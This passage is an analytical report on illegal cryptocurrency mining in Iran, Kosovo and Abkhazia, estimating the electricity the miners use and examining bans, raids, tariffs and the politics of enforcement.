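The match is not proof, because licensed farms may have had newer machines, and miners can disguise their internet addresses. Some hidden miners surely stopped too, but the centre concluded that more than half of Iran's miners had ignored the order. Even if every licensed farm obeyed, their shutdown freed only about 209 MW, while the national shortfall exceeded 10,000 MW.

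### Seasonal shutdowns after 2021

The government restricted mining again in the winter of 2021. In June 2022 it cut power to 118 licensed farms, according to Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000*, while illegal mining continued in mosques, schools and shops. TechCentral had warned that the 2021 ban might drive licensed miners into the black market. That had not happened on any large scale by June 2022, since the number of licensed farms had more than doubled in a year.

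The summer shutdown later became routine. Licensed farms lose their power supply from 22 May to 22 September. Hadi Sefidmou, who oversees mining at Tavanir, gave these dates in a 2026 company statement published by the Iranian news agency ILNA. Licensed farms are therefore idle for a third of the year, while unlicensed farms pay less for power and can run all year.

Blackouts returned in late 2024, when power stations were again short of fuel for the winter. Summer bans could not ease a shortage at that time of year, and by 2026 there was little licensed mining left to cut. Sefidmou told the news agency ISNA that year, in an interview reprinted in the newspaper Kayhan, that licensed mines used very little electricity and that more than 90% of unlicensed miners took unauthorised power from the grid. The yearly shutdowns probably made licences less attractive, though falling mining income may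 have driven out some licensed firms anyway.

### How large was the hidden load?

Alavi gave 300 MW as the figure for mining in general in January 2021, and Tavanir counted only 209 MW in licensed farms that May. In 2026, Sefidmou estimated unlicensed mining at 2,000 MW. These official figures are commonly summarized as about 300 MW of licensed mining and 2,000 MW of unlicensed mining, which would make 87% of mining unlicensed, close to Rouhani's 85%. That summary combines figures from different years and treats Alavi's figure for mining in general as licensed mining alone.

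The table compares these with other estimates. Mostafa Rajabi-Mashhadi, a spokesman for the electricity industry, gave his estimate to the news agency IRNA in January 2021. CoinGeek's *illegal crypto mining threatens iran power grid* quotes Akbar Hasan Beklou, head of the Tehran province electricity company. Tabnak reports the highest figure, which came from Alireza Salimi, a member of parliament. The last row comes from a second study by parliament's research centre, on mining's effect on national electricity use. Mehr News Agency summarised that study in September 2026.

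| Estimate | Licensed (MW) | Unlicensed (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alavi, January 2021 | not given | 100–300 | 300 |
| Rajabi-Mashhadi, January 2021 | not given | over 300 | not given |
| Tavanir and Rouhani, May 2021 | 209 | about 1,180 (from the 85% share) | about 1,390 |
| Research centre, summer 2021 | not given | under 800 | not given |
| Beklou, 2025 | about 70 (from the 5% share) | about 1,330 | over 1,400 |
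| Sefidmou, 2026 | "very limited" | over 2,000 | not given |
| Salimi, 2026 | not given | 3,750 | not given |
| Research centre, 2026 | not given | not given | 930–1,200 |

Sefidmou did not explain the 2,000 MW figure, but the estimates in the statement ILNA published give a similar total. He estimated that more than 500,000 unlicensed machines were running and that each used 2,650 kWh a month, a constant draw of about 3.7 kW. At that rate, 500,000 machines would draw 1,840 MW.

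These assumptions don't fit Iran's recorded hash rate. A machine that draws 3.7 kW at 30 J/TH, the efficiency of an Antminer S19 Pro, makes about 120 terahashes per second, so half a million of them would make about 60 exahashes per second. The research centre put Iran's hash rate at only 10 exahashes per second at the end of 2025. Either Tavanir overestimated the number of machines or how much power they use, or most Iranian miners were hiding their location.

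In the first of its two methods, the research centre converted the 10 exahashes into electricity use by assuming old machines that compute 13 to 15 terahashes per second and draw 1,300 to 1,500 watts. This gave 1,040 to 1,150 MW. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, since machines of average efficiency (20 J/TH) would need only 200 MW.

The second method did not depend on the type of machine. When the authorities shut down the internet nationwide in the winter of 2025–26, miners could no longer reach the Bitcoin network. A week later, electricity demand between 3 and 5 a.m. was about 930 MW lower than before. Most offices and shops are closed then, so much of the drop could have been mining, though warmer weather or idle factories might explain part of it. On the other hand, the method misses miners with satellite connections, as IRIB News, the state broadcaster's news agency,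 noted in its summary.

About 1,000 MW is therefore the best-supported estimate for late 2025, but the load may since have fallen sharply. The research centre found that Iran's hash rate dropped to about 2 exahashes after the war of early 2026, which would need only about 200 MW on the same assumption about machines. Sefidmou and Salimi gave their much higher figures after that drop, and neither official explained the difference. Many miners may have lost their connections or masked their addresses without switching off their machines.

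Tavanir and Alavi both had reasons to prefer particular numbers. Tavanir has to answer for blackouts, and a large hidden load shifts blame from the company to criminals. Its chief executive, Mohammad Allahdad, used the research centre's findings to argue for harsher penalties, according to another Mehr News Agency report. Alavi's business depended on mining looking harmless. The research centre had less to gain from a high or low figure, although it works for the parliament that was considering the penalties.

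### Fuel, old plants and cheap electricity

Mining worsens Iran's power shortages but is not their main cause, according to the research centre. In the centre's study, the national shortfall peaked at 14,700 MW in summer, and mining accounted for about 6% of that. Mining accounted for a larger share, 14%, of the energy shortfall over the four hot months, because mines run day and night while the shortage rises and falls.

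The centre estimated that removing all unlicensed mining would still have raised the share of summer hours with no shortfall from 5.2% to 33.6%. The effect on the worst hours would have been smaller, with shortfalls above 10,000 MW falling from 17.9% of hours to 12.3%.

Tabnak attributes the wider shortage to years of low investment, growing consumption, limits on generation and the grid, and problems with fuel supply. Selling power below cost contributes to several of these, because users have little reason to save it and the utility earns too little to replace old plants. Subsidised gas causes a similar problem in winter, when homes and power stations compete for it.

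The research centre estimated that supplying the miners took about 2 billion litres of diesel a year, or an equivalent amount of gas, at a cost of $1.5 billion. At the hashprices of October and November 2026, 10 exahashes per second would earn only $94 million to $147 million a year. The centre's figure values the fuel at about 75 cents a litre, more than Iran might get for gas it cannot easily export. Even so, the fuel Iran gave up through the subsidy was probably worth several times as much as the coins, most of which hidden miners kept.

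### Raids, rewards and hiding places

Inspectors look for unusual patterns of electricity use, and the authorities have also used spies and paid informants. In July 2025 the largest reward was 200 million toman, about $2,300, according to Iran International. By 2026 an informant received 3 million toman for each of the first ten machines found, 2 million for each of the next ten and 1.5 million for each one after that, so a tip about a 20-machine farm earned 50 million toman.

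The number of machines seized is as uncertain as the number running. The research centre counted 221,163 seized between 2019 and 2021, with a combined load of 621 MW, though they were not all running at the same time. Tavanir's total since 2019 had reached about 290,000 by 2026. The newspaper Javan reported 267,000 for the Iranian year ending in March 2026 alone, which cannot be right if the other two counts are correct. Its figure is more likely a running total misreported as a single year's.

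Javan also reported that inspectors seized about 14,000 machines in six months of 2026. At that pace, they would need almost 18 years to seize the 500,000 machines Tavanir believes are running, even if miners bought no more.

Shutting down unlicensed mining is slow because the sites are small. In Tehran province, officials found 45 farms with 881 machines in the first months of the Iranian year that began in March 2026, according to Young Journalists Club, a state-run news agency. The farms averaged about 20 machines and 67 kW each. Tavanir would have to find more than 60 of them to save as much electricity as it did by disconnecting one average licensed farm in 2021. AI developers could not spread the machines training one model across small sites so easily, because those machines constantly exchange results.

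Miners have hidden machines in homes, schools and mosques. Blockworks' *Iran Cracks Down on Crypto Miners as Electricity Demand Surges* mentions photographs of machines running inside a mosque. Other miners dig tunnels, bury their machines or tap power lines directly, according to CoinGeek's *iran launches crackdown on illegal btc mining operations*. If they tap the line before the meter, the customer's bill shows nothing unusual.

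In ordinary homes, price changes seem to have worked better than raids. Households now pay a higher rate as they use more electricity, and the research centre calculated that mining at household tariffs is no longer profitable. It can still be profitable on agricultural, commercial, industrial and public tariffs. Miners have moved to farms, disused industrial estates and power stations, where they use electricity meant for running the plant.

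### Miners with state or military ties

There is little solid evidence about who owned the large mines. During the January 2021 blackouts, the journalist Masoud Nouri wrote of rumours that Chinese investors and a "military body" had set up the Rafsanjan mine together, and he asked the Energy Ministry to explain. Iran International presumed that the body was the Revolutionary Guards, a military force with extensive business interests. The joint Iranian-Chinese venture is documented, but any military share in it is unconfirmed.

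Even if the mine had military partners, Tavanir still closed it, at least temporarily. The mine was licensed and drew 175 MW at one site, so it could not be hidden. Political protection would be more useful to an unlicensed miner who needed officials to ignore a tapped line or an odd meter reading.

Mining on power stations' own supply is better evidence of inside help, since an outsider could hardly install machines there without someone at the plant knowing. It suggests that staff or managers were complicit, but it does not show that the government or the military ran the mines. The research centre recommended checking how much electricity power stations use themselves, and Allahdad promised to do so.

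### Criminal penalties in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 parliament approved the first article of a bill that would make it a crime to use electricity, gas or liquid fuel for unlicensed mining. Offenders would lose their machines and pay for the energy at the export price, plus a fine of two to four times that amount. IRIB News published the text, which would also allow prison sentences for repeat offenders and require telecommunications companies to give the energy ministries data that could help locate miners.

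Under the bill, businesses that repeatedly mined on an industrial, agricultural or commercial connection could lose their operating licences, unless the owners could show that they hadn't known about it. The penalty targets the places miners have moved to since household tariffs rose. Licensed mining would remain legal.

Iran was facing another winter gas shortage when parliament voted. A vice-president had warned of restrictions on factories, power stations and households, according to the Russian news agency Prime. Catching more hidden miners would save some fuel, but Iran also ran short of gas in January 2021, when mining used only a few hundred megawatts by the estimates of the time.

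## Kosovo: an emergency ban and unmetered power in the north

Kosovo banned crypto mining in January 2022, during a winter of power cuts and very expensive electricity imports. The country has about 1.8 million people and declared independence from Serbia in 2008, which Serbia does not recognise. Much of the mining was in four Serb-majority municipalities in the north, where households had paid nothing for electricity since 1999. Mining used very little of the country's power, and the ban soon became part of the dispute over who governs the north.

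### The shortage of December 2021

Kosovo gets most of its electricity from two coal-fired plants, Kosova A and Kosova B. Together they have only five working units, all built between 1962 and 1984, according to Albeu's *Kosovo invested half a billion euros in energy*. When one unit fails, the country loses a large part of its supply.

That happened in December 2021. TRT World's *Kosovo just banned crypto mining. Why?* reports that the failure forced the government to import more than 40% of the country's energy while prices were soaring across Europe. Figures that the finance minister, Hekuran Murati, published in January imply that imported power cost 20 to 40 euro cents per kWh. Kosovo regulates what most customers pay, so the state had to cover much of the cost. Its financial support to the energy sector reached €246 million in 2022, according to the OECD's *Energy Prices and Subsidies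 in Kosovo*.

Kosovo's grid operator, KOSTT, began running its network independently in December 2020. Serbia responded by blocking commercial trade over the lines between Serbia and Kosovo, which made imports harder. Telegrafi's *Derisa priten faturat e reja të rrymës, Kosova paguan edhe për bllokadën* cites an estimate by Kosovo's Economy Ministry that the block leaves up to 600 MW of transmission capacity unused. Traders have to bring power in through Albania, North Macedonia and Montenegro instead, which costs more when those lines are full.

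The government began cutting supply on 22 December and declared a 60-day emergency two days later, with scheduled blackouts every day.

### The legal route to the ban

Mesazhi's *Qeveria shpall masa emergjente për kufizim të furnizimit me energji* reproduces the text of the emergency decision, which set up a ten-member technical committee chaired by the Economy Ministry. The other members came from the energy regulator, the grid operator, the state power producer, the companies that distribute and sell electricity, and four other public bodies. The committee could recommend emergency measures, including limits on commercial activities connected with particular energy sources. The economy minister could then adopt a recommendation as a binding decision.

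The committee had met only twice when the minister, Artane Rizvanolli, announced on 4 January that she was acting on its recommendation to stop crypto mining, bne IntelliNews reported. Parliament had not voted on the ban, and Kosovo had no law on crypto mining. Legislators had drafted a crypto bill in October 2021 and expected to pass it by the end of that year, but it was still pending.

Arber Jashari, a legal expert, argued that the ban lacked a sufficient legal basis because no law regulated mining. The government could restrict electricity, but its power to outlaw one use of electricity was less clear, according to Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Intensifies Hunt for Banned Crypto-Mining Machinery* (2022).

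The wording of the emergency decision supports this objection. It binds public institutions and energy companies to the minister's measures and does not mention private individuals. So Rizvanolli could probably have told a supplier to disconnect a mine, but it is doubtful that she could have made police confiscate machines from someone's home.

The Government of Kosovo later tried to fill the gap. On 16 December 2022 it approved its *Draft Law on Amending and Supplementing Law No. 05/L-081 on Energy* (2022), which would let the minister impose energy-saving measures on individuals and companies during an emergency. A ban on crypto mining is the last measure listed, after limits on decorative lighting and on heating open spaces. The fines would be small, €50 to €200 for an individual and €300 to €1,000 for a company. Inspectors could also confiscate the equipment, which would hurt a miner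 far more than a fine.

### Free electricity in the north

The four municipalities are North Mitrovica, Zvečan, Zubin Potok and Leposavić. Most of their residents reject the authority of the government in Pristina, and they stopped paying for electricity after the war of 1999. By the time of the ban, they had not received a bill for 22 years. The government put the cost at about €12 million a year.

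Other customers paid part of this through their bills, which included €40 million for the north's electricity between 2012 and 2017. A court in Pristina annulled the charge in October 2021. According to Taylor's *Kosovo Cracks Down on Bitcoin in Serb Majority North*, KOSTT announced a month later that it would stop supplying the north for free. The argument over who should pay was already under way when the power station failed.

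Mining spread across Kosovo after bitcoin's price began rising in 2017. Power was cheap throughout the country, but in the north it was free, and people there rented out attics, basements, garages and whole houses to miners.

A miner from North Mitrovica, called Dragan in RFE/RL's *Used To Free Electricity, Kosovo's Bitcoin Miners Are Now Facing Difficult Times*, kept his machines on his balcony. He said he made up to €2,000 a month, about five times the average income, and paid nothing for power. By his account, an investment of €3,000 to €4,000 earned about €300 a month, so a miner could recover it in 10 to 13 months. His own equipment was worth €20,000 to €30,000, which fits the income he reported.

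The public paid for the electricity. If each €300 of monthly income came from one machine, Dragan had about seven. At 1.5 kW each, the machines would have used roughly 7,700 kWh a month, and importing that much power would have cost €1,500 to €3,100. His mining may therefore have cost the public as much as it earned him.

Another miner, whom Reuters interviewed, paid about €170 a month for electricity and made a profit of around €2,400, so power took only 7% of his income before other costs. Mining was very profitable that winter even for people who paid for power. Free power made the most difference to owners of old, inefficient machines.

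### The raids of January 2022

Police began raiding mines within days of the ban. They took machines in South Mitrovica on 6 January. Two days later they carried out their largest operation in Leposavić, where they helped customs officers seize 272 bitcoin machines and arrested one person. The same weekend they seized 39 devices in or near Pristina and six in Vushtrri. They also stopped a vehicle that was carrying 116 graphics cards near Drenas. Miners use these cards for cryptocurrencies other than bitcoin.

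By 12 January the police count had reached nearly 430 devices, almost two-thirds of them from Leposavić. The total was far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of machines in Kazakhstan. Most of Kosovo's miners had a few machines at home, and some had borrowed money to buy them.

Some miners stopped before being raided. Dragan said he was shutting down because he could not afford to lose his equipment. Others probably kept mining or sold their equipment. The day after the ban, sellers were still advertising new machines online, including a batch of 100. Ardian Alaj, co-owner of a crypto exchange in Pristina, said mining machines could not be distinguished from other household appliances by their electricity use. He also asked what would happen to people who had imported machines legally and paid about 29.5% in customs duty and VAT.

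### How much power could the ban save?

Murati said the machines seized in Leposavić would use about 300,000 kWh a month running continuously, as much as 500 homes. That is a constant load of 0.4 MW, or 1.5 kW per machine. Old bitcoin miners draw about that much, so his figure is believable. He estimated that importing the power would cost €60,000 to €120,000 a month.

Kosovo had about 0.01% of the world's hash rate, according to estimates based on miners' internet addresses. Bitcoin mining worldwide drew an average of about 21,700 MW at the end of 2025, and less in 2022. Kosovo's miners would therefore have drawn at most 2.2 MW if their machines were about as efficient as everyone else's, though older machines would have needed more.

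The table compares several estimates with Kosovo's average demand of about 790 MW in 2025. The last row gives a rough ceiling for the north. It assumes that the €12 million a year bought power at 5 cents per kWh, and it includes heating, lighting and all other uses there.

| Basis of the estimate | Load (MW) | Share of average demand |
|---|---|---|
| 272 machines seized in Leposavić | 0.4 | 0.05% |
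| All 430 devices seized by 12 January, at 1.5 kW each | 0.65 | 0.08% |
| 0.01% of world bitcoin mining | up to 2.2 | 0.3% |
| All unpaid electricity in the north | about 27 | 3.5% |

The hash-rate estimate may be too low, because miners can hide their location and the figure leaves out people who mined other coins with graphics cards. But even three times the estimated load would have been under 1% of national demand. Kosovo was importing more than 40% of its electricity at the time, over 300 MW on average, so stopping the mines could not have ended the blackouts.

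None of these estimates supports the view of Shyqyri Haxha, an electronics researcher at Royal Holloway in London, who told TRT World that mining's consumption was "outsized" relative to Kosovo's general consumption.

The financial saving was small too. At 40 cents per kWh, closing 2.2 MW of mining for 60 days would have saved about €1.3 million, roughly half a percent of the state's support to the energy sector in 2022. The saving was still worth having in an emergency, and ministers would have struggled to defend free power for miners while cutting off families who paid their bills. Murati made a similar argument, saying the government would not allow the "illegal enrichment of some, at the expense of taxpayers".

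### Was the ban aimed at the Serb north?

An activist who knew how the government reached its decision told TRT World that the ban made practical sense in a crisis, but was also meant to deal with Serbs who used large amounts of energy to mine. Ferat Shala, who chaired parliament's economy committee, said his committee had sped up its work on a crypto law because of the mining in the north. Both accounts suggest that the unpaid power in the north was one of the government's reasons for acting, though neither shows that the government invented the energy argument.

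The location of the seizures is weaker evidence of motive. Police found most of the machines in the north, but that is where free electricity had attracted the most miners. They also raided Albanian-majority areas, including Drenas and Vushtrri.

A critic quoted by TRT World called the ban a "silly PR stunt", and others said the government should have enforced the existing law against illegal electricity use. Enforcing it would have saved more power, but the government would have had to bill or disconnect tens of thousands of Serbs, whose unpaid bills were already a major obstacle in the EU-mediated talks between Kosovo and Serbia. Confiscating a few hundred machines was much easier, and it let the government enforce a rule in places where it had limited control.

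Serbia objected most strongly to a later round of raids, on Orthodox Good Friday in 2023. Its government office for Kosovo called them continued harassment of the Serbian people, according to DigitalMoneyBox's *Police in Kosovo Seize Crypto Mining Rigs From Serbs*. Blerim Vela, chief of staff to Kosovo's president, replied that Serbia was openly supporting crime in the north and presenting police work as an attack on local Serbs. No foreign government appears to have asked for the mining ban.

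### Renewal in 2022 and the law of 2024

The first emergency was due to end in late February 2022. In August, with import prices rising again, parliament approved new measures that included another mining ban, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Kosovo adopts emergency measures to secure electricity supply* (2022). These lasted 60 days, and parliament could extend them to at most 180, or until about the beginning of February 2023. The Good Friday raids came more than two months after that, so police must have relied on a new emergency or on other laws, such as those against taking electricity illegally.

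The crypto bill from 2021 was still a draft in May 2024, when PwC's *Draft Law no. 08/L-295 for Crypto-Assets* (2024) summarised it. Parliament passed it on 31 October as *Law No. 08/L-295 on Crypto-Assets* (Assembly of Kosovo, 2024), which took effect that December. The law permits licensed mining, but only with electricity that miners buy on the liberalised market or generate themselves from renewable sources. Miners who use any other supply face the penalties for illegal electricity use. A company that operates without a licence can also be fined €5,000 to €20,000.

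Kosovo therefore no longer has a blanket ban in 2026, but few miners are likely to benefit. In 2025 the country used about 1,650 million kWh more than it generated, and it spent around €250 million on imports in the first eleven months, or roughly 16 euro cents per kWh. The true average was probably lower, since Kosovo also exports power at some hours, but an average machine earned only 5.4 US cents per kWh at the hashprice of November 2026. Anyone paying close to the import price would lose money. Miners with their own solar or wind power could still profit if that power was cheap enough.

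Licensing has also been slow. The law gave the authorities six months to issue detailed rules. The Central Bank of Kosovo approved its *Regulation on Licensing of Crypto-Assets Service Operators* (2025), which deals with exchange services, in August 2025, almost three months after that deadline.

### Who supplies the north now

Kosovo and Serbia agreed in June 2022 on a plan to carry out their 2013 and 2015 energy agreements. According to *Kosova ndalon tregtinë e energjisë me kompani serbe. Çfarë nënkupton kjo?*, the four northern municipalities now have their own supplier, Elektrosever, which belongs to Serbia's state power company but is registered under Kosovo's laws.

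A registered supplier can meter and bill its customers, which would remove the main attraction for miners more reliably than raids. But some people in the north may still not pay for what they use, because Telegrafi reports that the two sides have never fully carried out the agreements. The arrangement could also break down. In November 2026 Kosovo banned electricity trading with Serbian companies in response to the blocked lines. It exempted Elektrosever, but Prime Minister Albin Kurti warned that later measures could affect the company if Serbia kept the lines closed.

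### The emergency of November 2026

Kosovo was short of power again by then. Its own plants had met only 76% of demand in 2025, and one of the two units at Kosova B was late returning from repairs. On 16 November 2026 the government declared another 60-day emergency, which parliament approved with 61 votes. The measures require a hydroelectric plant at Ujman, in the north, to run at peak demand and public institutions to save electricity. Mesazhi's *Qeveria shpall masa emergjente për furnizimin me energji elektrike, për 60 ditë* does not list a mining ban among the measures.

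Opposition politician Hykmete Bajrami doubted the hydroelectric plant would help much, since its capacity is only about 30 MW, according to Albeu's *Bajrami warns*. By the hash-rate estimate, the mines Kosovo banned in 2022 used less than a tenth of that much power. The new emergency declaration also sets up another technical committee, which can propose further measures if the shortage gets worse.

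## Abkhazia: repeated bans that did not hold

Abkhazia banned crypto mining in December 2018, legalised it in 2020 and banned it again a few months later. The current ban runs to the end of 2026, but in November 2026 the state power company, Chernomorenergo, estimated that almost 13,000 machines were still running.

Abkhazia has about 240,000 people and broke away from Georgia in a war in 1992–93. Most countries regard it as part of Georgia, but Russia recognises it as independent, keeps troops there and supports its budget. Russia also supplies electricity in winter, when the Inguri hydropower plant, the territory's only large source, cannot meet demand.

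### A shared dam and a winter shortage

The dam at Inguri (also spelled Enguri) is on the Georgian side of the conflict line and the power station is on the Abkhaz side, so neither side can run the plant alone. Georgia takes 60% of the output and Abkhazia 40%, according to *Russia provides Abkhazia with additional free electricity for February* by JAMnews, a Caucasus news site. Abkhazia's share met its needs until about 2020. Output falls in autumn and winter, when the reservoir is low. Demand rises at the same time because Abkhazia has no gas supply or central heating, according to Interfax's *В Абхазии постепенно восстанавливают электроснабжение* (2026).

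According to official figures in Abkhazia-Inform's *Развитие и модернизация энергетического комплекса Абхазии* (2026), the grid received 2,478 million kWh in 2025, an average of 283 MW. Inguri supplied 67% of this, Russia 29% and a small hydropower plant the other 4%. Registered customers received 1,867 million kWh. The remaining 611 million, a quarter of the total, was lost in the network or used without being recorded. This is about equal to Abkhazia's annual shortage, which Chernomorenergo puts at 600 to 700 million kWh.

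In Kazakhstan the shortage lasted a few hours at a time, so miners could have helped by switching off during the evening peak. In Abkhazia, water for hydropower runs low for months. From autumn onwards, mining at any hour adds to the shortage, because the plant could otherwise save the water it uses to power the mine.

### Near-free power and few other incomes

Electricity in Abkhazia cost about half a US cent per kWh in early 2021, less than a tenth of the price in Georgia, according to TRT World's *Bitcoin miners blamed for energy crisis in Abkhazia*. At that price, running a 3.5 kW machine all month added about $13 to a bill. The local newspaper *Novy Den* (2021) cited official data that about 70% of the population paid nothing for electricity, and raising the tariff could not deter miners who did not pay their bills.

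TRT World interviewed a man it called Inal, who had been out of work for more than two years. In August 2020 he and two friends spent $20,000 on 50 processors and set them up in an abandoned house near Sukhumi, the capital. They earned almost $5,000 a month and had recovered about 80% of their investment by November. Then blackouts and a police crackdown made him stop. He said there was no other way to earn that much in Abkhazia. Pensioners, shepherds and construction workers were also familiar with mining, according to a Novaya Gazeta report summarised in JAMnews' *Why Abkhazia has become a 'cryptocurrency paradise'*.

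### The 2018 ban and the open border

The first ban came under President Raul Khajimba. According to JAMnews' *Abkhazia bans cryptocurrency mining*, Chernomorenergo disconnected 15 farms, which it said had used as much electricity as the entire Sukhumi region. The government wanted homes, public services and industry to have power first. It also objected that no law covered mining, so the farms paid no tax.

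But the government did not ban imports of mining machines, and it had no working system of fines. Customs officers cleared the machines and then had to "start looking" for them, customs chief Guram Inapshba said in Cryptonews' *Bitcoin Mining Rigs Are Pouring into Abkhazia…Where Mining Is Illegal*. Mining quadrupled in a year and a half, according to JAMnews' *Rolling blackouts return to Abkhazia following failure to rein in cryptocurrency mining*, though the article does not explain how this was measured. Still, reports in 2018 put the number of farms at several dozen, and the economy ministry later estimated that at least 625 had been set up.

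### Legalisation for one autumn

In September 2020 the government of the new president, Aslan Bzhania, lifted the ban. Miners had to register and pay 1.5 rubles (about 2 cents) per kWh, and the government stopped imports of mining machines for two months. It hoped to raise 500 million rubles ($6.5 million), according to *Abkhazia without electricity and business above all*, an opinion article by Khashig, JAMnews' editor in Abkhazia. If that was a one-year target, miners would have had to pay for 333 million kWh, equivalent to a steady load of 38 MW.

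Few miners registered. Opposition groups put the share at no more than 20%. That figure is partisan but believable, because registering meant paying several times the household rate. Iran's export price for licensed miners discouraged registration in the same way. The state also stood to lose money on miners who did pay. Khashig noted that Russian power cost Abkhazia 2.6 rubles per kWh, 1.1 rubles more than the miners' tariff.

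By the beginning of October Abkhazia had used up its share of Inguri's output. In early December a substation caught fire and half of Sukhumi lost power. A Chernomorenergo director blamed illegally connected mining machines, the news site OC Media reported. The company then cut supply across the territory for six hours a day. Residents of the village of Duripsh, angry about the blackouts and low voltage, seized a substation.

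### The second ban and its loopholes

Inguri closed in early 2021 for overdue tunnel repairs that were to last until May, and the authorities banned all mining, according to IWPR's *Cryptocurrency Threatens Abkhazia’s Energy Access*. The ban now also covered imports of mining machines. ForkLog reported that it ran until 31 March 2022 and that parliament approved fines and criminal liability for illegal mining. These measures did not end the shortage, and on 28 June 2021, a month after the plant was due to reopen, Chernomorenergo began cutting power for two hours a day.

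The penalties had large gaps. A miner faced criminal charges only if a farm drew more than 300 kW, which is about 90 modern machines. When police found one, several people would each claim to own part of it, and each received only an administrative penalty. The interior minister, Robert Kiut, described this in JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"* and proposed prosecuting whoever owned or rented the building. Liability also covered only illegal connections to Chernomorenergo's grid, so people with their own small hydroelectric plants could mine freely. A bill to ban mining completely had passed its first reading by early 2025 but not its second.

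### The winter of 2024–25

Rolling blackouts began on 1 November 2024, when the reservoir was low, and a political dispute with Russia then made the shortage much worse. On 15 November protesters stormed the parliament building over an agreement that favoured Russian investors. Bzhania resigned, and deputies later rejected the agreement. Abkhaz officials said that Russia had withheld 1.8 billion rubles ($18 million) of aid, according to The Moscow Times' *Energy Crisis Grips Abkhazia After Russian Investment Deal Scrapped* (2024). Russia was also reportedly charging market prices for electricity because Abkhazia had not met its commitments, which included ratifying the agreement.

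From 9 December, homes had electricity from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. and for two periods of 2 hours and 20 minutes during the day. JAMnews reported that the night supply came from small purchases of Russian power, each lasting two or three days, and that the latest had used up the remaining budget. Schools closed for a week, according to Meduza's *Breakaway Georgian region of Abkhazia suspends school and plans Internet shutdown* (2024). Benson (2024) reported in *Abkhazia sees the Kremlin's dark side* that by 11 December Inguri had shut down and the territory had no electricity.

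A group of women confronted the energy minister, Dzhansukh Nanba, about his work. Khashig wrote that the police and security services surely knew where the large mining farms were, and that their chiefs should resign if they could not close the farms.

On 18 December, while parliament was considering the mining ban, the deputy Adgur Kharazia shot dead his colleague Vakhtang Golandzia and wounded another deputy, Kan Kvarchia. Witnesses told JAMnews that the men had been arguing about whether to ban mining outright or allow it at small hydroelectric plants. Kharazia fiercely opposed mining. Benson wrote the day after the shooting that the motive was unclear but probably linked to the economic crisis.

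Abkhazia's acting leader, Badra Gunba, asked Russia for help on 21 December, and free electricity began to arrive two days later. Chernomorenergo still had to bring back scheduled power cuts on 2 January and lifted them only on 7 February, according to Caucasian Knot's *Майнинг-ферма обнаружена в Абхазии* (2026). Russia had agreed to give 327 million kWh, which the company expected to last until about 18 February. The aid averages about 240 MW over those eight weeks, which was probably most of the territory's supply. If miners had run throughout at the load Chernomorenergo estimated, they would have used between a sixth and a fifth of the aid.

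### Turning off the internet at night

The December schedule left miners with ten hours of power every night. Miners earn nothing while offline, so the government's energy security headquarters asked internet providers to disconnect the whole territory from midnight to 7 a.m. on 10 December. The providers complied, according to ForkLog's *Abkhazia Shuts Down Internet to Combat Illegal Mining* (2024).

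Officials cut the internet, in effect admitting that they could not find the mining machines. If every miner had switched off, the seven-hour cutoff would have saved about 300 MWh, roughly what Abkhazia uses in one hour. It also disconnected everyone else, and miners could still run between 9 p.m. and midnight and during the daytime periods.

### Raids on homes and farms on official property

The headquarters included the energy, interior and finance ministers, the customs committee and Chernomorenergo, and it sent teams into flats and private houses. JAMnews described a man it called Beslan, who had bought one machine for 150,000 rubles ($1,500) and kept it on his balcony in Sukhumi. Police confiscated it while he was at work, and television showed his home in a crime report. He had kept mining through the blackouts because the machine used 3.5 kW, the same as an oil heater he had turned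 off. His reasoning is sound on a cold day, since both devices turn all their electricity into heat, but in mild weather a household would turn the heater off while a miner would keep the machine running.

Security forces seized more than a thousand machines in raids over three weeks of one February, according to JAMnews' *Energy crisis in Abkhazia*. At that pace, they could seize 13,000 machines in about nine months if miners bought no more. Clearing Iran's dispersed miners would take far longer, so the number of machines alone does not explain why Abkhazia's bans failed.

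Weak enforcement was part of the reason the bans did not hold. The warehouse for seized machines was full because officials could destroy them only with a court order. "We don't catch or prosecute murderers, so what can be said about miners?" said Otar Khetsia, the head of the customs committee. He doubted that any new law would matter without the will to enforce it.

Some mining farms operated where officials might have been expected to notice them. One of the farms seized that February had 171 machines in a car repair shop near Chernomorenergo's building. In November 2026, customs officers and police found nine machines on a state citrus farm in the resort of Pitsunda. Khashig claimed in 2020 that the owners of the largest mining farms belonged to the political elite, both in government and in opposition.

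Firm evidence of this is scarce. When police found a large farm in the former mining village of Akarmara, social media users said it belonged to someone close to President Bzhania, while the Interior Ministry named two ordinary residents, according to JAMnews' *Large crypto-mining farm discovered in Abkhazia; owner said to be "influential person"*. The ministry took a week to report the find, and many people did not believe its account. The locations and the delay suggest that some miners had protection, but they don't show who provided it.

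### The remaining 40–45 MW

In November 2024 Nanba said that no large farms were still operating. He added that a "stress test" by Chernomorenergo earlier that year had shown miners still using 40 to 45 MW. Alper, in *Abkhazia Says It Has Shut Down ‘All Large Crypto Mining Farms’*, attributes the statement to the Russian news site EADaily. Chernomorenergo's head, Timur Dzhindzholia, repeated the figure on 9 December, according to Interfax's *Abkhazia to temporarily shut down Internet in Abkhazia to counter cryptocurrency mining* (2024). He said this demand amounted to about 350 million kWh a year, slightly more than half of the shortage.

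That comparison counts twelve months of mining, but the shortage occurs mainly in winter. Abkhazia expected to be short of about 300 million kWh between January and March 2026, according to Ekho Kavkaza's *Россия поставляет в Абхазию «социальный переток» электроэнергии* (2026). Miners drawing 40 MW would use about 86 million kWh in those months, or 29% of the gap. The share is higher if it includes the water that stopping mining in autumn would save, because the reservoir can hold some of it until winter. Either way, closing every crypto mine would still leave Abkhazia short of power.

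The load in 2026 seems to be much the same. *Власти Абхазии не смогли победить нелегальный майнинг* (Caucasian Knot, 2026) reports that Said Blabba, Chernomorenergo's head of sales, estimates there are almost 13,000 machines. A farm of 49 machines that police found in March 2026 drew 162 kW, or 3.3 kW each. At that rate, 13,000 machines would draw 43 MW. This figure may not be independent evidence of the load, because the company could have calculated the number of machines from its own load estimate.

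Blabba also said that inspectors had found no large farms because miners had moved their equipment into private houses, which inspectors cannot enter without a court's permission. Recent seizures fit his account. In September 2026 police took 45 machines from a private property in the village of Pakuash, according to Апсныпресс's *45 майнинг-аппаратов изъяли в в селе Пакуашь* (2026), and in November they took 11 from a house in Sukhumi.

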